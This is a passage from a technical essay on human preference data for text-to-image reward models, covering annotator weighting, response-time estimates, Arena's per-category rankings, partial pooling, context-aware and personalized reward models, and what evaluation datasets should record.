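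The choices from Midjourney and Pick-a-Pic are different because they come from individual users who presumably had their own purposes. Some of those users may well have wanted a phone background without mentioning it in the prompt. But one user's choice doesn't show what someone with another purpose would have chosen from the same images.

None of the three reward-model studies tests what happens when annotators have different uses in mind for the same prompt and images. In the poster experiment, the model can see the context. In the HPSv3 mixture, the sources mostly contain different images, so the model may be able to recognize some contexts from the images' style, and nobody measured accuracy separately for each intended use. In the first stage of HPSv3++, the model isn't shown the question, but there are no separate models to compare it with.

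The closest test is still Siththaranjan and colleagues' study of chatbot answers. The model trained on pooled judgements scored harmful answers above harmless ones far more often than the model trained on harmlessness alone. The effect could be much smaller for images, since making a good slide and making a good phone background probably conflict less than helping with a harmful request and refusing it.

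Researchers could test pooling directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could show the same pairs of images to two random groups, asking one to choose images for slides and the other to choose phone backgrounds. They could then train one model on each group's choices and a third on an equally large mix of both, with no record of the intended use, and test all three on new pairs for each use. They would have to keep the pairs on which people disagree. If the mixed model did worse mainly on pairs that the two groups ranked differently, collecting more choices without recording the use would not help, and developers would need to record it and give it to the model.

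## Weighting some annotators more than others

Even within one context, researchers may give some annotators more weight than others, for three main reasons. The first is consistency. Someone who clicks at random adds only noise, so ignoring their answers makes the result more precise. The second is representation. If half of a product's users are over 50 but only a tenth of the annotators are, each older annotator can count for more, so that the average better represents the users. The third is relevance to the intended use. A company that prints T-shirts cares most about judgements people made with T-shirts in mind.

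These reasons can conflict. Someone who rates phone backgrounds may get a low weight for disagreeing with the other annotators but a high weight because most customers want phone backgrounds. Dutta and colleagues suggested weighting annotators by consistency, but whether that is wise depends on how researchers measure consistency.

### Estimating reliability from votes

The usual method adds one number per annotator to the Bradley–Terry model:

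probability that annotator u prefers image i to image j = σ(γ_u × (s_i − s_j))

Here s_i and s_j are the images' scores, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry curve. γ_u describes how closely annotator u follows the scores. If image i scores one unit higher than image j, an annotator with a γ of 2 picks image i 88% of the time, one with a γ of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with a γ of 0 picks at random. An annotator with a γ of −1 picks it 27% of the time.

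This version comes from *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019). An older method, CrowdBT, from *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013), assumes that each annotator reports the opposite of their Bradley–Terry choice with some fixed probability. Someone who does so 20% of the time picks the better image at most 80% of the time, however obvious the difference, but an annotator with a low γ still gets obvious cases right. CrowdBT therefore seems better suited to describing annotators who click carelessly, and γ to describing those who have trouble seeing small differences.

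Nobody knows the scores or the γs in advance, so the researchers estimate them together:

1. Start with every γ at 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.
2. Keep the γs fixed and adjust the scores to make the observed votes more likely. If the current scores give image i a 60% chance and annotator u picks it, that vote pushes the two scores apart in proportion to γ_u × (1 − 0.6). This is how γ acts as a weight.
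3. Keep the scores fixed and adjust the γs. An annotator's γ rises if their votes follow the scores more closely than the model predicted, and falls if they follow them less closely.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

An annotator's γ therefore measures agreement with the fitted scores, which mostly reflect other annotators' choices. It doesn't measure whether the annotator would give the same answer again. Estimating γ takes a fair number of votes, although researchers can pull the estimates for people with few votes towards the average. The early Arena data, with fewer than three votes per user, would provide almost no basis for an estimate.

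### How much the weights help

Jin and colleagues tested their method on two datasets with known answers. In one, 624 people made 12,728 comparisons of how hard English texts were to read. In the other, 199 people each compared the populations of 16 pairs of countries. The table shows how well each method's ranking matched the true one, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse).

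| Method | Reading difficulty | Country population |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.347 | 0.752 |
| CrowdBT | 0.374 | 0.771 |
| Bradley–Terry with γ | 0.376 | 0.791 |

These gains are small. The 15 countries make 105 pairs, so an increase from 0.752 to 0.791 means that the ranking ordered 94 pairs correctly instead of 92. The figures are also each method's best results across four settings of a tuning parameter, and at two of those settings the γs did not improve the results on the country data. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain on the reading data, from 0.340 to 0.375.

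The gains can be much larger when annotators differ more. When Jin and colleagues simulated three very accurate annotators and six very poor ones, the γs raised tau from 0.879 to 0.964. Tau rose from 0.614 to 0.966 when a third of the annotators voted in reverse. When all nine were equally accurate, the γs made almost no difference (0.931 against 0.933).

Xie and colleagues also proved that if annotators differ in reliability, estimating γ gives more precise scores than ignoring it, with enough data. But the proof assumes that all the votes come from one shared set of scores, which isn't true when people judge images for different uses.

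### When a consistent minority looks like noise

Suppose six annotators judge images A, B and C for T-shirts, and three judge them for phone backgrounds. All nine are equally careful. The true scores for T-shirts are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, and the scores for phone backgrounds are the reverse. So the T-shirt annotators choose A over C 88% of the time, and the phone annotators choose C over A just as often. The table shows the results of fitting three models, each with a single set of scores, to a large number of these votes.

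| Model | γ, T-shirt group | γ, phone group | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |
| γ can't be negative | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| γ can be negative | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The ordinary model at least shows that the overall preference for A is weak. If γ can't be negative, the best fit sets it to 0 for the phone group, as if those three people had clicked at random, and their votes have no effect. If γ can be negative, the result is worse, because every phone vote for C over A counts as a vote for A over C. The T-shirt order then looks about as certain as if all nine people had judged T-shirts.

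The votes don't show which group to reverse. Changing the sign of every score and every γ leaves all the predicted probabilities the same, so the model fits the data equally well whichever group is labelled "adversarial". Jin and colleagues resolve this by starting every γ at 1, which assumes that most annotators are trustworthy, so the larger group determines the order. If the researchers hired four more phone annotators, making seven against six, the same method would put C first and reverse the T-shirt votes.

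In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) simulated a method that trains a reward model along with a positive or negative trust value for each annotator. They describe the method as following "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". With three reliable annotators and one who voted in reverse, it learned the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, it learned the wrong direction in all 200. In a larger test with ten annotators, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and its accuracy changed sharply at equal numbers.

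Even the majority rule depends on the reward model's initial scores. These results come from a model that scored everything equally at first. When the model started with large random scores, it learned the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable annotators and one whose ratings were reversed.

Exactly opposite preferences are probably rare for images, since hardly anyone wants distorted hands on either a T-shirt or a phone. Partial disagreement is more realistic, and it lowers an annotator's weight instead of making it negative. After the rough correction for noise, preferences for T-shirts and phone backgrounds in the experiment by Dutta and colleagues had a correlation of about 0.5. If that is right and the fitted scores mostly follow the T-shirt group, phone annotators would get a γ about half that of equally careful T-shirt annotators, or somewhat less. This lower γ is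 harder to notice than a negative one because it looks just like ordinary carelessness.

Other measures of reliability have the same weakness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a true preference for each pair of chatbot answers and scores annotators by how often they report it. If the estimated true preference is A over C, a phone annotator in the example would seem wrong 88% of the time.

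Measures of agreement can make the mistake look like an improvement. Two of the nine annotators picked at random agree about A and C half the time, as they would if everyone flipped a coin. If we remove the phone group, agreement rises to 79%. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that, in data annotation generally, high agreement scores reward researchers for removing people who see things differently. That is a real danger, but some annotators do click at random, and keeping their votes doesn't protect minority opinions.

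### Tasks with a correct answer

In defense of these methods, they were largely not meant for matters of taste. CrowdBT is designed to predict a "gold-standard ranking". Jin and colleagues chose country populations partly because these have a right answer, unlike films. Xie and colleagues say that their method is for standardized assessment, not for satisfying individual preferences, and they leave the case of experts split into opposing camps to future work.

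Some questions about images do have correct answers, such as whether a sign is spelled correctly or a hand has six fingers, so it makes sense to estimate annotators' reliability on them. But this works only if most annotators tend towards the correct answer. If only one annotator in nine knows how a Braille device works and the others choose a prettier picture with the hands in the wrong place, the expert will get the low γ. Including some questions with known answers would help to prevent this.

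For questions of taste, a strongly negative γ is more useful for flagging an annotator than for weighting their votes. Few people deliberately choose the worse picture, so an annotator who seems to has probably misread the instructions or is judging by a different standard. Researchers should find out which before reversing the annotator's votes.

### Better ways to measure consistency

The obvious repair is to give every image a separate score in each context and judge annotators only against the scores for their own context:

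probability that annotator u prefers i to j in context c = σ(γ_u × (s_i,c − s_j,c))

In the example, both groups then get a γ of 1, and the model finds both orders. This requires recording the context of each rating, and ideally having some annotators work in more than one context. If nobody does both tasks, doubling all the phone scores and halving the phone annotators' γs would leave the predictions unchanged. The model could still rank images for phones, but its results wouldn't show whether phone annotators were less careful or had weaker preferences.

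Estimating a smaller group's opinion also takes more annotations per item. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that separates careless answers from systematic disagreement between groups, and found this pattern when testing the method in simulations where 10% of the answers were spam. Part of the reason is that random assignment leaves many items with no annotators from the smaller group. If a minority makes up a tenth of a large pool and three people judge each item, about 73% of items will have no judgement from the minority. With 15 people per item, about 21% will still have none.

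Another option is to compare annotators with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a reliability score based on whether a person gives the same answer later, with different wording and with the options in a different order. A careful phone annotator would get full weight no matter how many others disagreed. Changing the order also helps identify people who always click on the left image, since they would look perfectly consistent if the pair were repeated in the same order.

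But this requires extra answers, and someone can be consistent for a bad reason, such as always picking the brighter image. Consistency may also be related to opinion. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, so giving them less weight would raise the average harm rating. Researchers should check whether the weights change the result and, if they do, whose opinions count for less.

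### Weights for a population or a use

To weight for representation or intended use, researchers multiply each context's average rating by its share of real use, instead of its share of the ratings, and add up the results. This doesn't require them to judge which annotators are reliable. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate, averaging human judgements within each group of items and weighting the groups by their size in the full set. If researchers choose items at random within each group, the estimate is right on average even when one group has far more judged items than another.

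In the earlier example, image X averaged 3.6 on phones and 2.2 on T-shirts, and image Y averaged 2.6 and 3.0. If three phone annotators and six T-shirt annotators supplied those ratings, a plain average would put Y ahead, 2.87 to 2.67. But a wallpaper app with 80% of its use on phones and 20% on T-shirts should choose X, which leads 3.32 to 2.68 when each context is weighted by its share of use. With the same method, a clothing company with 90% of its use on T-shirts and 10% on phones should choose Y, which leads 2.96 to 2.34.

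Groups of people can be weighted in the same way. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard for language models. It estimates a basic skill for each model, then adjustments for how much annotators of different ages, ethnicities and political views like it. The researchers weight the results by each group's share of the census population. This is a useful example for image leaderboards, but the adjustments are added together, so the estimates would partly miss a preference found only among, say, older people of one ethnicity.

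### Who chooses the shares

We can't estimate each context's share from image ratings, because they measure how much people like images, not how often they need them. Usage logs and surveys can help, but someone still has to decide what to count, such as people or images. Suppose 100 people each make one phone background and 10 designers each make 50 T-shirt graphics. Phone backgrounds account for 91% of the people but only 17% of the images. Both figures are correct, and the choice between them depends on whose satisfaction the result is meant to measure.

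Whoever will use the result and is accountable for it should therefore choose the weights. A clothing company can reasonably base them on its own sales. The operators of a public leaderboard have a harder choice because their readers have many different uses, so they should at least publish the shares they chose. Usage logs are also biased. People will rarely use a model for phone backgrounds if it is bad at them, so weights based on past use would make that weakness look unimportant.

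Weighting also makes the average noisier when a context has few ratings but a large share of real use. With six T-shirt annotators, three phone annotators and 80% of use on phones, each phone annotator counts eight times as much as each T-shirt annotator. If individual ratings are equally noisy in both contexts, the weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average of about 4.5 annotators.

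The loss of precision can be far worse. If only 2 of 200 ratings are for phones, but phones make up half of real use, the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average of 8 ratings, because half of it depends on two people. More T-shirt ratings won't help. It is better to decide each context's share before collecting data and then recruit enough annotators for each important context. Weighting can't correct for a context with no ratings.

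### Weighting choices by response time

These weights can also be applied to side-by-side choices. They correct the mix of contexts, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the weighted votes still shows little about how strongly people feel. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose estimating the strength of preference from how long each choice takes.

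They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology of how people make decisions. A person's evidence starts at zero and moves up and down at random, but with an average drift, v, towards the option they prefer. They choose A when the evidence reaches an upper boundary, b, and B when it reaches a lower boundary, −b. A stronger preference makes the drift faster. If we ignore how long the choices take, the model gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

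The table shows what the model predicts when b is 1, with time in arbitrary units.

| Strength of preference (v) | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the strength of a preference doubles from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change, but the average response time falls by almost half. Response times are therefore most informative when preferences are too strong for choices to distinguish them well.

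Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each choice from its response time. When b is 1, a choice made in 0.25 units of time has a weight of 3.0, one made in 0.5 units has a weight of 1.0, and one made in 1 unit has a weight of 0.16. Weights are positive for choices of A and negative for choices of B. They prove that the average of these signed weights equals the average preference in the population, apart from chance, however much people differ. This holds even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. When b is unknown, they estimate it from the response times, and the result still approaches the true average as the data grow.

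In the earlier example where 80% of people mildly prefer A and 20% strongly prefer B, A wins 52% of the votes although the average preference favours B. With enough data, weighting the choices by response time would put B ahead. The impossibility results for anonymous choices don't apply because the response times add information.

### Whether response times work for images

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on an existing experiment in which 98 people chose between a smaller reward that day and a larger one later, but not on images. For the experiment, they compared each method's estimate of how people weigh money against delay with the average of separate estimates for each person. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two estimates point in the same direction, was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without. Response times improved the estimate,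 but ordinary Bradley–Terry was already nearly right. The task also had only two features, and preferences between images are far more complicated.

An earlier study, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025), used images from Pick-a-Pic but simulated both the choices and the response times with an existing reward model, PickScore. Its method learned the scores more accurately than one that used only choices. However, the simulated times followed the drift-diffusion model by design, so the experiment can't show whether people's response times follow it too.

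Sawarni and colleagues also assume that everyone shares the same preferences. For a single pair of images, their method amounts to dividing the average choice (+1 for A, −1 for B) by the average time. In the 80%/20% example, this gives about +0.05, which still favours A. Recording response times is therefore not enough if the model does not account for differences between people.

People can be slow to choose for reasons other than a weak preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) covers the theory behind using response times to measure preference strength, but notes that the relationship is complicated. Annotators of generated images have to read the prompt before they choose, and long prompts take longer to read. Some people are also more cautious than others. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same boundary, but acknowledge that this may not be true. If it isn't, a cautious person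 with a strong preference could take as long to choose as a hasty person with a weak one.

Very fast clicks are another problem. With b at 1, an accidental click after 0.05 units of time would count as about 19, more than six times as much as a choice made in 0.25 units. If the interface places images left and right at random, such clicks will mostly cancel out over a large sample, but they will add a lot of noise. Researchers would probably need to remove implausibly fast answers before weighting the rest.

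Still, response times are easy to record, so image leaderboards and dataset builders have little reason not to collect them. As a simple test, researchers could ask people to choose between images and say how strongly they prefer their choice, then check whether faster choices go with stronger preferences after allowing for prompt length and each person's usual speed. Even if they do, response times won't correct the mix of contexts, so researchers will still need to weight contexts by how often each occurs in real use.

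## Reporting results separately for each context

Researchers who publish a separate result for each context don't have to decide how much weight to give each one. A clothing company can look up the scores for T-shirts and ignore the rest. But each separate score is based on fewer ratings than an overall average, so it is noisier, and sometimes the overall average is a more accurate estimate even for a single context.

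### Arena's seven categories

In 2026, after analysing more than 4 million prompts, Arena introduced separate text-to-image rankings for seven categories: commercial design, 3D images, cartoons and fantasy, photorealistic images, art, portraits, and text rendering. It calculates each ranking the same way as the overall one but uses only votes on prompts in that category. A prompt can belong to several categories or to none. Photorealistic images are the most common, at about 43% of prompts, while 3D images make up about 10%.

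Some models rank quite differently across categories. On 28 January 2026, Qwen-image-2512 was 13th overall but 6th for portraits. Flux-2-dev did well in commercial design, art and text rendering but poorly in portraits.

Models several places apart can still differ little in quality, because many have similar scores. In the portraits ranking that Arena (2026) published on 9 April, only 21 points separated 10th place from 16th. On the standard Elo scale, a 21-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Alibaba's highest-placed model, probably still Qwen-image-2512, was 13th for portraits by then, with a plausible range from 10th to 20th.

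Sometimes one model is so far ahead that the category hardly matters. In April, Arena (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 led all three of its image leaderboards, one for generating images and two for editing them. Its 242-point lead in text-to-image means it would win about 80% of comparisons with the runner-up, so it very probably led all seven categories too. Similarly, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026), MAI-Image-2.6 improved on its predecessor in every category, by 79 points overall and 91 in text rendering.

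The race has since become closer. On 21 November, Arena had GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst first with 1420 points, 23 ahead of GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst. With a lead that small, the winner could easily differ between categories. (That ranking uses 2.2 million votes, fewer than half of June's total, so it probably leaves out some prompts or older votes.)

Arena's categories sort prompts but don't record what voters wanted the images for. One sample portrait prompt describes a woman in pink-tinted sunglasses, and whoever wrote it may have wanted a profile picture, an advertisement or a character for a story. Another asks for an album cover, which reveals the purpose, but its category also includes logos, packaging, merchandise and website layouts. If one person enters a prompt for a slide and another enters the same prompt for a phone background, their votes go into the same ranking even if they prefer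 opposite images.

Scores also depend on who votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site updated GPT-Image-2's score in May to reflect its full user base. The score was 1512 at the April announcement and 1386 in November. Some of that drop may come from the change in voters, but adding new models also shifts scores.

Arena sometimes adjusts for differences between contexts instead of splitting its data. In May it began counting chatbot votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons between two models. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat had an advantage. Arena added a term for each effect to its Bradley–Terry model so that the new votes wouldn't distort the scores. This works for an effect that is the same for every model, such as a preference for the left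 side, but it wouldn't reveal that one image model is unusually good at portraits.

### What splitting costs

Even Arena's scores become less precise when it splits its votes. In the photorealistic ranking that Arena (2026) published on 9 April, Z.ai's only model had 1,982 votes and a margin of error of ±13 points. For portraits, it had 1,029 votes and a margin of ±17 points. Most studies have far fewer ratings, so the loss of precision can outweigh the benefit of reporting each context separately.

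Suppose 27 people rate an image, nine in each of three contexts, and ratings within each context have a variance of 0.81. We want to estimate the average rating the image would get as a phone background if an unlimited number of people rated it.

1. The mean of the nine phone ratings is right on average, so its expected squared error is just its variance, 0.81 ÷ 9, or 0.09.
2. The mean of all 27 ratings has a variance of only 0.81 ÷ 27, or 0.03. But it estimates the average over all three contexts. If the true phone average differs from that by d points, the expected squared error is 0.03 + d².
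3. The pooled mean is therefore better only if 0.03 + d² is less than 0.09. This requires d² to be less than 0.06, so the true phone average must lie within about 0.24 points of the true overall average.

In general, with n ratings in the context, N ratings in total and a variance of σ², pooling gives the lower expected error if:

|d| < σ × √(1/n − 1/N)

The limit rises to 0.42 points with three ratings in each of three contexts, as in the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, and falls to 0.08 with 81 in each. Pooling is therefore most useful when data are scarce, and a large dataset should nearly always be split if the contexts differ at all.

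The same rule applies to the difference between two images. Here, d is how much one image's lead on phones differs from its overall lead, so a shift that changes both images' ratings equally doesn't count against pooling. If different people rate each image, the variance doubles and the limit rises from 0.24 to about 0.35.

Researchers don't know d. They can estimate it by subtracting the pooled mean from the phone mean, but the standard error of that estimate is 0.24 points, equal to the limit. Nine ratings per context are therefore too few to tell whether pooling would help, unless the contexts differ a great deal.

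Splitting also leaves fewer prompts in each context. Otani and colleagues needed more than 100 prompts to rank four image models consistently, even though the models differed considerably. A benchmark that divided 200 prompts equally among seven categories would have fewer than 30 in each.

### Partial pooling

Researchers don't have to choose between the two means. Partial pooling combines them, relying more on the context's own mean when it has more ratings:

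estimate = w × context's own mean + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

τ² is the variance of the true context averages around the overall average. If the overall average is known precisely, using it as the estimate for a context gives an expected squared error of τ², while using the context's own mean gives σ²/n. A weighted average of the two gives w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ², and the formula for w minimizes this error.

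The table shows the results when σ² is 0.81 and τ² is 0.04, which means context averages typically differ from the overall average by about 0.2 points.

| Ratings in the context | Weight on its own mean | Error, own mean | Error, overall mean | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| 81 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| 900 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.001 |

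Suppose an image averages 3.9 as a phone background and 3.3 overall. If nine people rated it as a phone background, the estimate is 3.3 + 0.31 × 0.6, or about 3.5. If 81 people did, it is about 3.8.

Researchers can estimate τ² by subtracting the variance due to noise from the variance of the context means. If the context means have a variance of 0.13 and noise accounts for 0.09, the estimate is 0.04. Three contexts are far too few to estimate τ² well for a single image, but researchers can average the estimates over hundreds of images.

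They should also remove any constant difference between contexts before pulling ratings towards each image's overall average. If people rate every image half a point lower as a phone background, pulling the phone ratings towards that average would make them too high. It is better to pull each one towards the average minus half a point.

Partial pooling is more accurate on average, but it hides real exceptions. If an image is truly 0.6 points better than average on phones, a partially pooled estimate from nine ratings will typically show only about 0.18 of those 0.6 points. Differences shrink most in the contexts with the fewest ratings, which may be the ones that matter to a small group of people. Researchers should therefore publish each context's own mean and number of ratings along with the pooled estimate.

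### Correcting each annotator's scale

The same formula can be used for annotators. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested this on PRISM, the dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. Raj starts with a reward model trained on everyone's choices and gives each person a straight line that converts its scores into that person's ratings:

person's rating = a × reward-model score + b

Raj fits a line to each person's ratings, where b is higher for more generous people and a is higher for people who use more of the scale. Raj then moves a and b separately towards their population averages, moving them further for people who gave fewer ratings. The table shows the typical error, on a 100-point scale, in predicting new ratings from 1,394 people.

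| Method | Error in points |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with partial pooling | 23.33 |

Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.6% compared with one line for everyone, but most of that improvement came from fitting a separate line for each person. The main advantage of partial pooling is that it needs less data. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the single line, while partial pooling was better than the single line with five or more. With about three ratings, it was worse. It also made predictions worse for 28% of people.

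Most of the benefit comes from correcting for how generously people rate. Adjusting only b reduced the error by 7.5%. This makes the predicted ratings more accurate, but it can't improve predictions of which reply someone prefers, because a rising line keeps the replies in the same order. The model picked the preferred reply 68.3% of the time, whether it used one line for everyone or partial pooling.

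A separate line for each context would have the same limitation. The reward model can capture a change in how the images rank between contexts only if it receives the context as an input along with the images.

### Giving the context to the model

A reward model that takes the context as an input can learn from all the data and still rank the same images differently for slides and phones. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues studied this approach for text in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). They divide the task into two steps, first choosing a context and then judging the answers within it. For example, if someone asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one about vitamins is better for a nutrition class, while one about restaurant sales is better for a business competition.

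They proved that the error in a predicted preference is at most the sum of two parts:

error ≤ error in judging the right context + difference between the model's judgements in the right and the assumed context

Suppose people prefer a plain picture to a busy one by 2.0 points on phones, and the model predicts 1.5. For slides, it predicts that the busy picture is better by 0.5. If someone wants a phone background but the model is set to predict ratings for slides, its prediction is wrong by 2.5 points. Of this error, 0.5 points come from the inaccurate phone prediction and 2.0 from using the wrong context. Better training can reduce the first part, and the second may disappear if the developer asks people what the picture is for.

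To test whether models use the context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples. Each pair of answers came with one context that favoured the first answer and another that favoured the second, so a model without the context could only guess. An ordinary reward model's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 86.7% when it was given a short description of what mattered. A version trained on similar examples reached 98.5%.

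These gains are much larger than we should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the examples so that the context always decided the answer. They also tested the models on 1,000 real choices from Arena's chatbot comparisons, using GPT-4 to guess a likely context for each. Adding these contexts raised the ordinary model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 79.3%, and the specially trained model's from 77.2% to 78.1%. Either context mattered little for most of these choices or GPT-4 often guessed it wrong.

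Models can also ignore the context. In 39% of the chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the answer that people had preferred even when the instructions said that bad answers should get higher ratings. The specially trained model did so in 52%. A developer who adds the intended use to an image reward model should therefore check that changing the use changes the scores.

If nobody states the context, a model may be able to infer part of it from a user's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. Their model predicted 53% of these choices without a profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the real profile. But the simulated users had consistent tastes, and real people's choices are probably harder to summarize.

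### Image reward models for individual users

Most of this work on images concerns who is judging. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, with 15 people rating each image. Their model, PAMELA, predicts a person's rating from the image, the prompt, and the person's background and earlier ratings.

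When tested on people who were not in its training data, PAMELA correctly predicted which of two images a person rated higher 66.3% of the time. HPSv3, which predicts the same rating for an image regardless of who is rating it, was correct 64.3% of the time. Some of this small gain may be unrelated to personal taste, because PAMELA was trained on ratings from the same project and HPSv3 was not. Many of the pairs were also nearly tied, and PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80% when Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with similar ratings, though HPSv3 improved too.

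Pairs on which people disagree are a better test of personalization, since a single score can't be right for both sides. On these pairs, PAMELA was right 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people, compared with 50% for guessing. So it can learn something about individual taste, but not much from the 15 ratings it had for each new person.

The researchers also used reward models to improve prompts, then had people compare the resulting images. The table shows the images' Elo scores.

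| How the researchers chose the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the person judging | 1065 |
| PAMELA, for someone else | 1038 |
| Original prompt | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |

Images made for the person judging scored 27 points higher than images made for someone else, which corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons. Most of PAMELA's advantage over HPSv3 therefore came from images that people liked in general. The test covered only six people's tastes and 18 prompts.

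*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) reports larger gains. Its model, PIGReward, writes explanations of a person's earlier choices, then uses them to select criteria for judging new images. The table compares PIGReward's accuracy on four datasets with that of the best model given no information about the person and the best general-purpose model given the same earlier choices.

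| Dataset | No information about the person | General-purpose model with earlier choices | PIGReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 59.9% | 61.5% | 63.8% |
| PIP | 51.7% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| PASTA | 69.9% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| PIGBench | 67.9% | 64.2% | 84.9% |

The most impressive gain, on PIGBench, is also the least certain. The dataset has only 75 user records, and the reported percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 comparisons, in which PIGReward got 45 right and the best model without personal information got 36. The researchers also removed sets of images that people were unlikely to disagree about, so personal taste probably matters more in PIGBench than in ordinary use. On Pick-a-Pic, where people chose between images for their own prompts, the gain was about four percentage points.

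A simpler approach is to keep several existing reward models and learn how much weight each one should get for a given person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits these weights to a small number of choices. The method predicted about 90% of new choices by synthetic users, more than any single reward model did. But the synthetic users chose according to the same kind of weighted sum, so the test shows that the method can recover the weights and is little evidence about whether real tastes work this way.

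Other models adapt to the request instead of the person. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) describes a model that chooses its criteria based on the prompt and the images. This approach should help with posters, where the purpose is visible, but not when two people type the same prompt for different uses.

A person's past choices may not solve this problem either, since the same person may want an image for a slide today and a phone background tomorrow. The next step would be to train an image reward model on the stated use as well as the person's history, but this requires data that record both.

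### What a dataset should record

Researchers have often left out even basic facts about their human evaluations. Of the 37 papers that Otani and colleagues surveyed, mostly published between 2017 and 2022, only 20 included any human evaluation. All 20 reported the question annotators were asked, but just 11 reported the number of annotators, five the instructions, and four the number of ratings per image. None reported inter-annotator agreement.

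How raters are recruited can change the results considerably. Otani and colleagues had different groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rate how real the same 200 pictures looked. Half were photographs and half were generated by Stable Diffusion. Experienced workers gave the photographs 4.78 out of 5 and the generated pictures 3.81. Workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification gave them 4.58 and 2.65, which roughly doubled the gap from 0.97 to 1.93. The first group also worked about twice as fast, so carelessness probably explains much of the difference. A reader who didn't know how the researchers recruited each group could easily mistake this for a difference between image models.

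Some recent papers are much more thorough. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) gives the number of experts, their pay, the lighting, the screen and a limit of 30 images a day. Eldesokey and colleagues give confidence intervals for Krippendorff's alpha. But even data described in detail can be hard to separate later. *COMFYCLAW* (2026) includes its full instructions, but they call for a single score that combines fit to the prompt, beauty and image quality, so readers can't recover a separate score for each.

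Reported agreement can also be hard to interpret. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) reports that all annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer for 80.3% of images. But if three people each say yes 90% of the time without looking at the image, they will all agree 73% of the time. The percentage also counts any image with a single vote as full agreement. The researchers reused the questions from an earlier study but had to build their own rating website because the earlier team had not released the details of theirs.

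The reporting template that Otani and colleagues propose covers the question, instructions, interface, pay, qualifications and agreement, but not the intended use. To separate contexts, a dataset needs somewhat more information than the template covers, preferably for every rating.

| What to record | Why it is useful |
|---|---|
| The stated use, or that there was none | Separate results for each use, and weights that match real use |
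| An anonymous code for each annotator | Corrections for strictness, and estimates of lasting taste |
| The exact question, answer options and instructions | Separating a change of question from a change of opinion |
| Labels, reference pictures and other images on the screen | Checking whether this information changed the ranking |
| The date, order and duration of each answer | Detecting tiredness and changes of mind, and estimating strength of preference |
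| How the researchers recruited and screened annotators | Comparing groups and judging who the results apply to |
| Every individual answer, including "unsure" and "does not match" | Finding images that divide people or don't suit a use at all |

A rating website already has most of this information, so reporting it takes little extra work. Yet Maerten and colleagues list five large collections of choices between generated images, and none was designed to let researchers analyze each annotator separately. Pick-a-Pic does include user codes, so researchers can reconstruct each person's choices.

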